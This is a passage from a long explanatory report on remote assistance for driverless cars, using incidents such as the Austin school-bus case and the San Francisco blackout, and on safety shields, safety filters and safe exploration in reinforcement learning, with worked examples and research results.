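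Most of the remaining time presumably goes into understanding the scene, because the agent joins partway through and has not seen how the situation developed. Bainbridge describes plant operators with a similar problem, who came to work early to get a feel for the process. Companies therefore try to supply context. Zoox, for example, shows its staff the car's visual and audio input and its planned actions. Reducing the problem to a yes-or-no question also saves time, but it encourages the agent to look only for the answer and not at the rest of the scene.

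Agents may also feel pressure to hurry, because Waymo measures their performance by handling time as well as correctness. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This should discourage careless answers, but the penalty comes only after the car has acted on the mistake.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 am, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended, so Texas law required other drivers to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

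NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account, which is preliminary. Nobody crashed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so human drivers at the scene made the same mistake as the agent.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines. The car had been standing in front of the bus long enough for several other vehicles to pass, so a delay of 150 milliseconds could not have hidden the signals, although a frozen or blurred picture might have. The NTSB's account does not explain why the agent answered "No".

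All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the operator's picture was out of date. Waymo described a car that waited to take a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path.

The cyclist example is convincing because the car's sensors can measure a cyclist's position and speed. In Austin, the question was what the scene meant. The car could have rejected the agent's answer only if its software had a more reliable one, and then it would hardly have needed the agent's help. Letting the car reject advice therefore protects well against a suggestion to drive into something, but poorly against a wrong answer to a question the car could not resolve itself.

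Sometimes the advice also removes a safeguard. May Mobility says in its letter that its agents can approve driving choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. The car still has to validate the choice, but it would have stayed within its normal limits without the human's approval.

One improvement would be to require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If each agent is wrong once in 100 answers and their mistakes are independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. In practice they would see the same pictures, so the gain would be smaller, but waiting a few more seconds for a school bus does almost no harm.

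The software has also made this mistake by itself, so it would be wrong to blame these violations mainly on remote agents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by mid-November 2025, two months before the incident in Austin. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents had occurred after that update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

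Even so, remote assistance can make things worse. In the January incident, the car had stopped correctly, but it started moving again because of the remote advice.

### When many cars ask at once

A safety driver looks after one car, while remote agents share a fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If every car needed help at the same moment and each request took 30 seconds, the last car would get its answer after

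3,000 × 30 s / 70 ≈ 1,286 s ≈ 21 minutes

The average car would wait about half as long. The 30 seconds per request is an assumption, and simple questions probably take less time. At 10 seconds per request, the last car would wait seven minutes. The fleet has grown since February, and with 4,488 cars and the same 70 agents, the last car would wait 32 minutes at 30 seconds per request, though Waymo has presumably added agents too. Some of the 70 belong to a team that handles collisions and talks to the police, so fewer may be free for ordinary requests.

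On a normal day, this staffing looks generous. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in February 2026, or 23,800 miles an hour on average. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. Waymo says its cars need help less and less often per mile. Outsiders can't check how close the agents are to their limit, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help.

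Better software can make some kinds of requests for remote help much less common. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After Motional improved how its cars change lanes and avoid such obstacles, the share fell to about 6%. The company did not say how the total number of requests had changed.

The averages are a poor guide to a day when many cars have the same problem. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

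Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog.

The total workload should have been manageable. If the 1,593 long stops had needed 30 seconds each, they would have kept 70 agents busy for only 11 minutes. Either many requests came at once, each took much longer than usual, or the cars sent far more requests than there were long stops.

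A queue can form quickly when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving in a city during a power outage, and each needs a confirmation after every two minutes of driving. Seventy agents who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer 140 a minute, so each car gets a turn about every 7 minutes and stands still for about five of them. Removing the queue would take about 200 agents, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

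Companies can instead reduce demand for remote help. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark traffic lights better. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are overloaded. This prevents new trips from adding to the queue but does not immediately help cars already stuck at a junction.

### When stopping is the wrong response

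If the connection fails or nobody answers, the companies rely on the vehicle to stop by itself in a minimal risk condition. For example, Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars are designed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. This makes a lost connection much less dangerous in remote assistance than in remote driving, where it leaves the vehicle without a driver.

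But a stopped car can endanger other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which driverless vehicles stopped in the wrong place. In Austin in 2026, one blocked an ambulance near the scene of a shooting that had killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. Emergency workers steered the car away by hand. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. In bad weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

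These cases come from news reports, court documents and public hearings, so they cannot show how common the problem is. They do show a gap in the standard idea of a safe stop. Stopping reduces the risk that the car hits something, but the standard idea rests on the assumption that everyone else can drive around the car. Tandon and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when an ambulance needs the lane.

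A remote operator could also help when a car blocks an ambulance. The car is stationary, the harm builds up over minutes, and someone on the scene can explain what is needed. A network delay of half a second makes no difference, but someone must answer the phone and have a way to move the car.

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after colliding with a pedestrian, then moved again and dragged her 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise later said the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and had tried to pull over out of traffic. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before it showed the dragging.

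A remote operator would have had only 2.2 seconds to prevent this, the time a car takes to travel 6 metres at 10 km/h. The operator would have had to receive the pictures, realise that someone was under the car and send a command to stop. If the car could not move after a collision without a person's permission, the operator would have as long as they needed.

According to Waymo's letter, its collision alerts are designed to reach operators in about 100 milliseconds, but the car will pull over with or without their confirmation. Pulling over without waiting is sensible after a scrape on a fast road, where a stationary car may cause a second crash. If a person is trapped underneath, however, their safety depends on whether the car's sensors detect them.

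The companies reply that the car always remains responsible for driving. This is accurate but only partly reassuring, because the car can respond badly on its own. Cruise's car moved off by itself with a woman underneath it, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road during the San Francisco blackout.

### What the rules require

Since December 2025, a German ordinance has allowed companies to drive cars remotely on public roads for an initial five years, in operating areas that the authorities have approved.

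California's rules of April 2026 cover both remote drivers and remote assistants. According to the California State Assembly, companies must tell the DMV who their remote assistants are, and must train and certify them. Both drivers and assistants must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency workers. Companies must also state which tasks a remote driver may perform and under what circumstances.

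Everyone in these roles needs a valid driving licence, but the DMV accepts foreign ones, so Waymo can continue to use agents in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period. Remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit, even though fatigue affects them in the same way.

Since 1 July 2026, the rule most clearly relevant to the blackout has required companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be aware of the car's situation. This is a great improvement on 53 minutes, but that person still has to get the car out of the way.

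The Assembly's overview mentions no maximum latency and no minimum number of remote staff per car. A limit on latency would matter mainly for remote driving. For remote assistance, a more useful rule would require companies to show that they can cope when much of their fleet requests help at once, for example in a drill that simulates a citywide power cut.

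## Can an automatic shield replace human reflexes?

Remote drivers lose time to the data link before they can begin to react. An onboard computer can check an action before it takes effect, often within about a thousandth of a second. A shield does this check and lets through only actions from which the agent can still stay safe. It calculates the consequences from a model of how the environment behaves, whereas a Blocker imitates a person's decisions. If the model is correct, a shield can prevent catastrophes from the start of training, when the agent is still choosing actions at random. But someone has to supply that model, which is much harder for a city street than for a small grid of squares.

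### Working backwards from the crash

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent loses if it ever reaches a forbidden state, and the environment tries to force it into one. Engineers supply a safety rule and a simplified model that lists everything the environment might do after each action. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety.

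The computer starts with W₀, the set of all states that don't break the rule. It then repeatedly removes the states in which no action is sure to stay inside the set:

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : for some action a, every possible next state is in Wₖ }

The calculation reaches a fixed point when a round removes no more states. The remaining set, W, is the viability kernel under the environment's worst-case behavior. The shield allows an action if and only if every possible next state is in W. Every state in W has at least one such action, so the agent always has a safe move as long as the model is correct.

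One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The valve lets in up to 2 litres per second when open, and it must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres may flow in before it can close.

The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace any forbidden action the agent chooses with an allowed one. In a simulated driving task, an agent without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. Computing that shield took two seconds.

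### A car on a row of cells

Imagine a road divided into cells. At each step, a car can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and then it moves that many cells. It crashes if it has to move further than the gap to a parked lorry. At speed 3 with a gap of 5, it can brake to 2, then 1, then 0, and travels

2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells

so it stops with two cells to spare. The backwards calculation removes the following gaps for speeds up to 4:

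| Speed | Gaps removed in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | None | None | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | None | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth round removes nothing. At speed 3 with a gap of 5, the shield allows only braking. If the car kept its speed, it would end the step at speed 3 with a gap of 2, a state the second round removed. The car would still be undamaged, and a human supervisor might see nothing wrong, but it could no longer stop in time.

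If the brakes respond one step late, the car first travels another 3 cells at its old speed. It needs 6 cells in total to stop and has only 5, so a decision that was safe without the delay now causes a crash.

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues designed shields for this problem in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). Their shield receives an outdated state and keeps a list of the actions chosen since then. From these it works out every state the environment could now be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. In the example, it would require a gap of 6 at speed 3 if the car had kept its speed during the missing step.

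They tested such shields in a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driving program and delays of up to 1.5 seconds (three half-second steps). The longest delay is close to the estimated 1.8 seconds an attentive supervisor needs. At a junction with another car, the shields prevented a collision in every scenario, but with longer delays they braked earlier, often for dangers that never arose. A slow safeguard can therefore work if it keeps enough distance, but this makes the agent less effective. In a grid game, a robot collected treasure while avoiding a child who chased it. With a delay of three steps, it collected 26.8 treasures per game on average, compared with 42.5 without delay, and the shield intervened 122 times instead of 91.

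### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe, because wind can always blow a drone into a wall. A probabilistic shield therefore allows an action if its risk stays below a limit. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′)

where the sum covers all possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of eventually reaching a forbidden state from s′ that any later behaviour can achieve. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the least risky one.

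In one test, an agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava. With a shield set to a limit of 1% or 0.1%, it rarely slipped into the lava during training and soon earned a high reward. Without a shield, it eventually did reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

The weakness of this formula is that p is calculated as if the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on, but the shield lets it take another risk at that step. Small risks add up, as with the Blocker in Road Runner. Over 100 steps with a 1% risk each, a catastrophe is about 63% likely. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* but prefer such shields because the alternatives tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

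An ideal shield would keep every agent's total risk below the limit and never interfere with an agent that already stays below it. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does both when the limit is zero. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

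The proof uses a simple environment. A coin toss sends the agent left or right, each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and an agent is acceptable if its chance of dying is at most 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal action on only one side is therefore acceptable, while one that would choose it on both sides always dies and is unacceptable. When an agent on the left proposes the fatal action, the shield cannot tell what it would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an acceptable agent, but if it allows fatal actions on both sides, it fails to stop the unacceptable one.

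Heck and colleagues therefore settle for a shield that guarantees the risk limit is met and blocks as little as it can. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds choices the agent wanted to make to the allowed set, as long as the total risk stays below the limit. These additions take effect only from the next run, because relaxing the rules mid-run can break the guarantee.

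The table shows results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. For each shield, it gives the probability of a catastrophe, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task | Risk limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Older probabilistic shield | New shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
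| Drone delivery, smaller model | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Drone delivery, larger model | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

In the first three tasks, the older probabilistic shield either blocked as much as the zero-risk shield or blocked nothing. In the last task, it did better than the new shield on both measures, though its design didn't guarantee this. The new shield stayed within the limit every time. Even on the slowest task, it checked about 700 actions per second.

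### Barriers and backup manoeuvres

Real vehicles move continuously, and dividing their positions and speeds into cells quickly produces too many states. For the junction, Cano Córdoba and colleagues recorded distances in steps of 2 metres and speeds in steps of 1 m/s. Two cars give 1.1 million combinations, and a third would raise the number to 1.2 billion.

A control barrier function avoids the cells. It is a function h of the state x that is zero or positive while the agent is safe and negative otherwise. The agent may use any control input u for which

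ḣ(x, u) + α h(x) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The safety margin h can shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is near zero, and not at all at zero. An agent that starts safe and always satisfies the inequality therefore stays safe. A safety filter replaces the agent's input with the closest one that satisfies the inequality.

For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and distance d, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the brakes can slow the car by at most b, then h = d − v²/2b, and the inequality becomes a limit on the car's acceleration:

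u ≤ b × (αh / v − 1)

With b = 7 m/s² and α = 1 per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h may still accelerate by up to 1.2 m/s² when it is 30 metres from the obstacle. If it is still travelling at 50 km/h at 20 metres, it must brake at 3.9 m/s² or more, and at 13.8 metres it must brake fully. The filter therefore intervenes gradually, whereas a shield that waits until the last safe moment has to brake as hard as possible.

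Finding a suitable h for a complicated vehicle can be difficult. A simpler filter always keeps one backup manoeuvre ready, such as braking to a stop in the lane. Before each action, it predicts the result and checks whether the backup would still work from there. If so, the filter allows the action; otherwise it performs the backup, which it found to be safe one step earlier. However, it also blocks actions after which the car could no longer stop safely but could still swerve to safety.

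A safe backup can also leave the agent stuck. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent on a small grid and then placed new obstacles in its path. Without a shield, the agent hit them. With a shield that could only stop it, the agent stayed safe but never moved again. With a shield that looked one step ahead and compared the safe alternatives, it reached its goal without retraining, in about 6% more steps than the shortest safe route.

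### What the guarantee covers

The proof that a shield works depends on the model, the sensor data and the written safety rule. A mistake in any of them can lead to an accident even when the shield works as designed.

The driving experiments by Cano Córdoba and colleagues also included pedestrians at a crosswalk. Their model assumes that a pedestrian moves at most 1 metre per half-second, or about 7 km/h, but a running child can be faster. The rule forbids the car from driving faster than 7 km/h within 5 metres of a pedestrian ahead of it, so hitting someone at 6 km/h does not violate the rule. The shielded car never broke the rule in these tests, but it sometimes reached states with no safe action left because the model's steps were too coarse.

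If the environment does something the model rules out, the method of Alshiekh and colleagues counts the game as won and allows every action from then on. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees safety only in environments that match the model. On a road, slowing down and stopping would be better when the model turns out to be wrong.

Bad sensor data is probably the most serious problem for cars. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can prevent a state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system identifies an object correctly. In Tempe, Uber's software did not recognise that Elaine Herzberg was entering the car's lane until it was too late to stop, and a shield that relied on its classifications would have made the same mistake. The shield could have treated any unidentified object as if it might enter the lane at any moment, but the car would then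 also have braked for many people just standing at the roadside.

### When a shield blocks too much

A shield that prepares for the worst case soon leaves an agent with nowhere to go. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an obstacle can move one cell per step, so after three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their grid. A shield that plans three steps ahead has to keep the agent out of all 25, although the obstacle will occupy only one. With several pedestrians and cars nearby, the safest plan may be not to drive.

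A shield that allows a little risk can work much better than one that allows none. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in a city where the wind pushed it off course 5% of the time. A zero-risk shield forced it to take a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded agent did. Agents with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than agents with the zero-risk shield or no shield. Whether a 3% risk is acceptable depends on what the drone might hit.

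*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses another concern among researchers, that a filter limits how good the learned policy can become. It proves that the agent can still learn the best policy that stays in the safe set. That policy may be poor if an overly conservative model makes the set too small.

### Removing the shield after training

A shield that corrects every mistake also hides those mistakes from the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) examines action aliasing, in which the shield turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one. They all earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the action that was safe to begin with. The robot arm whose operator kept rescuing it from a bad grip had a similar problem.

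In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to cross a shared space while a barrier-function filter prevented collisions. When they removed the filter from robots trained with a standard algorithm, collisions occurred in 98% of the test runs.

Their remedy has two parts. The robots learn only from the actions the filter let through, so they never overvalue the ones it replaced. They also train on artificial situations just before a collision, in which the filter supplies the correct action. Ordinary training lacks these situations because the filter prevents them. The robots can practise them without moving, so they can't crash.

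With this method, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test runs without a filter. In the hardest test, with three robots and four obstacles, 93% of the robots reached their goals. Robots trained with an earlier method for removing the filter collided in 44% of runs in the same test, and only 11% reached their goals. The new method also worked on up to five small drones flying together.

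Removing the filter from a team of robots makes practical sense because the filter requires every robot's position and intended action, and its calculation for 20 robots took a third of the time available for each decision. But by the 3/n rule, 1,800 runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to one in 600 runs, which is far too high for a car near pedestrians.

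Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that their shield must stay on after training, because even penalties for blocked actions do not guarantee that the agent will stop choosing them. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation. The agent can then learn to work with the filter and avoid actions it would override.

### Automatic rescue in jets and cars

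The US Air Force has used a backup-manoeuvre filter for human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in F-16 fighter jets since 2014. The system continually predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

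In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet dived towards the ground. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover, but the student could not respond. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it up, and the student survived. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

Auto GCAS's designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would distrust a system that kept taking control. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment at which its manoeuvre still works. A pilot aware of the danger would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interrupts a pilot who is in control.

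An automatic shield is unusually well suited to keeping aircraft from flying into the ground, because the ground does not move, an accurate map exists, and a single manoeuvre is enough in most cases. The system also does not need to determine why the pilot failed to act. It could probably protect a learning agent from hitting the ground in much the same way, but not from hitting another aircraft.

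Automatic emergency braking in cars has a harder task, because other road users move and its sensors have to recognise them. Even so, IIHS researchers found that cars with collision warnings and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. The reduction in pedestrian crashes was about a quarter, with no clear benefit on dark roads without street lights.

False alarms, the reason for Uber's one-second pause, are also a problem for automatic braking, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Manufacturers can reduce false alarms by making the system brake later, but then it may only make the crash less severe. Automatic braking is therefore weaker than a full shield. It reacts when a crash is close but usually does not stop the car from approaching too fast. On the row of cells, a shield would prevent the car from reaching speed 3 with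 a gap of 2, whereas an emergency brake might activate only after the car had reached that state.

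## Can an agent explore safely when the dangers are unknown?

A shield needs a model of how the environment behaves, and for many real tasks nobody has one. The agent then has to learn which actions are dangerous, and the obvious way is to try them. Some newer methods avoid most or all of the harm, in one case on a physical miniature race car. But those that are safe from the first step all start with some knowledge of the danger, and their guarantees depend on that knowledge being correct.

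### A limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a second number at each step, the cost, alongside the reward. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent then looks for the policy with the largest

E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

among those that satisfy

E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where cₜ is the cost at step t and d is a limit that the engineers choose. They no longer have to decide how much reward a collision is worth, only how many collisions they will accept.

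Choosing the limit d is awkward for catastrophes because the formula limits an average. If each catastrophe counts as 1 and d is 0.01, the agent may cause an average of one catastrophe per 100 episodes, or 1,000 over 100,000 episodes. Discounting would allow somewhat more, because later catastrophes count for less. Engineers could set d to zero, but the agent would still have to learn from experience which policies meet the limit.

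The usual algorithms can also break the limit while they learn. Many of them charge the agent a price λ for each unit of cost and adjust the price after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

C is the cost the agent has just incurred, and η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises only when the cost exceeds the limit, so the correction always comes after the harm.

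In 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks, as an early attempt to measure progress on this problem. The company hoped for algorithms that would let a self-driving car, for example, "learn to avoid accidents without actually having to experience them". Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formalize the problem in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They expected training to move from simulators into the real world because interactions between people and AI are hard to simulate.

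Current algorithms fall short of that hope. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods that constrain cost and one that ignores it on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A policy typically incurred cost by touching a hazard or exceeding a speed limit, and it counted as safe if its cost stayed below 25 per episode. The table shows five of the eight methods after 500 million training steps.

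| Method | How it treats cost | Share of tasks where the final policy was safe | Tasks with the highest reward among safe policies (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Charges an adjustable price, as above | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update so that the expected cost stays bounded | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit | 71% | 8 |

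PPOLag was the safest but rarely got the highest reward, and no method was best throughout. PPOCost works like the large penalty that Saunders and colleagues tried in Atari games, and it did about as poorly. Safer behavior did not always reduce performance much, though. In one task, another constrained method avoided most hazards and still reached 31 goals in an episode, while the agent that drove straight through them reached 33.

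These figures describe finished policies, but Tomilin and colleagues also measured the excess cost during training for four methods on the easiest level. When a humanoid robot had to keep to a speed limit, all four methods ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. On two navigation tasks, every method clearly broke the limit because the agent had to discover which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it.

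Training from camera images was even harder. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy, not even the one that ignored the safety constraints.

Other recent work has the same difficulty with early training. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets its agents explore forbidden regions at first and becomes stricter later. Its two new methods did well overall, but neither found an acceptable policy in two of eight environments. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, violations stop after an initial phase in which the agent estimates what is safe, so the total harm does not grow with further training. But every policy the agent runs during that phase may be unsafe. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations likewise became much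 rarer in the later stages of training. This is a good result if a violation means a scratched bumper, but it does not prevent a fatal crash in the first hour.

Prior knowledge can make exploration safer, but someone has to supply it, for example as a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that on the successor to Safety Gym, even approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the agents performed at least as well as those trained with constrained methods.

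### Widening the known safe region

An agent that knows at least one safe way to behave can try slightly different ones and move outwards from there. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, does this for the settings of a machine. It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity between measured points and says how uncertain each prediction is. An untested setting x′ counts as safe if there is a setting x, already known to be safe, for which

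l(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h

Here l(x) is the lowest plausible safety level at x, given the measurements so far. L is the fastest rate at which safety can change between settings, and h is the lowest acceptable level.

Suppose a car is learning how fast it can take a bend, and its safety level is the distance it keeps from the edge of the lane. At 30 km/h it has kept at least 1 metre away. If engineers assume that each extra km/h reduces that distance by at most 10 centimetres, every speed up to 40 km/h is safe to try. The car tries 36 km/h, still keeps at least 80 centimetres away, and may now go up to 44 km/h. It continues until there is no distance left to give up, without leaving the lane.

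All of this depends on L. The assumption may be quite reasonable on a dry road, but on ice the tyres can lose grip suddenly, and then one more km/h makes a difference of far more than 10 centimetres. If engineers choose L = 50 centimetres to be safe, the car can try only 32 km/h after its first success, so it learns much more slowly. The agent can't measure the right value of L beforehand, because it would have to visit the places where safety changes fastest.

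Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that these methods have worked on real systems, but usually for only a few parameters. The methods also don't account for how one action affects which actions are possible later. This matters for an agent that moves around, because the only route to a safe destination may lead over a cliff.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) lets an agent visit a new state only if its measurements so far show that the state is safe, it can reach the state from those it already knows to be safe, and it can return to them through safe states. The last condition keeps the agent from entering a dead end that looks harmless, such as a crater with a flat floor and walls too steep to climb.

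Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety as the ability to return. They observed that the guarantees for exploration algorithms tended to rely on ergodicity, which means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Most physical systems are not ergodic, because they would break before the agent had explored much. Their algorithm therefore considers only policies that are guaranteed to be safe in this sense and picks the one that explores best, so it may miss the best policy overall. In experiments that included simulated exploration of Martian terrain, it still explored better than classical methods, presumably because a rover that gets stuck can't explore any further.

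This definition suits a rover on Mars, where the main danger is to the rover, but it suits a car on a city street less well. A car that has hit a pedestrian can usually still drive back to the depot, so the description of the state has to include the pedestrian. But once the state includes everything that matters, many harmless actions, such as using fuel or delivering a parcel, also count as irreversible, so someone still has to specify which losses count.

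### A cautious policy to fall back on

A robot arm or a car has too many possible states to check one by one. A more practical approach is to give the agent a cautious policy that already works and let it experiment only while that policy could still take over safely. This resembles a shield's backup manoeuvre, except that the agent has to learn how the environment behaves.

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, carries out the learning agent's action at step t only if

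(cost so far) + γᵗ × (pessimistic future cost) < d

The second term estimates the cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy from then on. The estimate is pessimistic because the agent adds a penalty wherever its learned model of the environment is uncertain. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy acts instead. Between runs, the agent practises inside its learned model, where crashes do no harm. It gets a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, so it gathers the data it needs to make its estimates less pessimistic.

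The researchers prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that the agent approaches the best permitted policy. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly, with known bounds, and that the cautious policy is safe. It covers only expected cost, and the researchers list stricter limits on particular states as future work.

SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training on five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second and had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Its cautious policy also came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. A person could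 hardly have supervised the car action by action, so this is good evidence that real-world exploration does not always need a person who can react in time, although the only obstacles were stationary tyres.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and a region where that controller is known to keep the system safe forever. Its shield makes the same check as a backup-manoeuvre filter, but predicts the result using Gaussian processes trained on past experience. The agent may take an action only if every likely path stays safe and leads back into the region.

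By the end of training, the agent caused no violations in any of ten simulated tasks. On a road with a speed limit, it earned about the same reward as an agent trained with PPOLag, which broke the limit in every test. It caused some violations early in training, because the Gaussian processes had too little data to estimate uncertainty well. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than these results. For a one-legged hopping robot, the accepted risk was 0.0001 per step, which adds up to 10% over an episode of 1,000 steps.

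The known safe region for that hopping robot was too small, so the shield rejected the learned policy's action at every step and the backup controller ran the robot the whole time. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright but learned nothing it could use. The researchers acknowledge that finding large enough safe regions for complicated machines remains an open problem.

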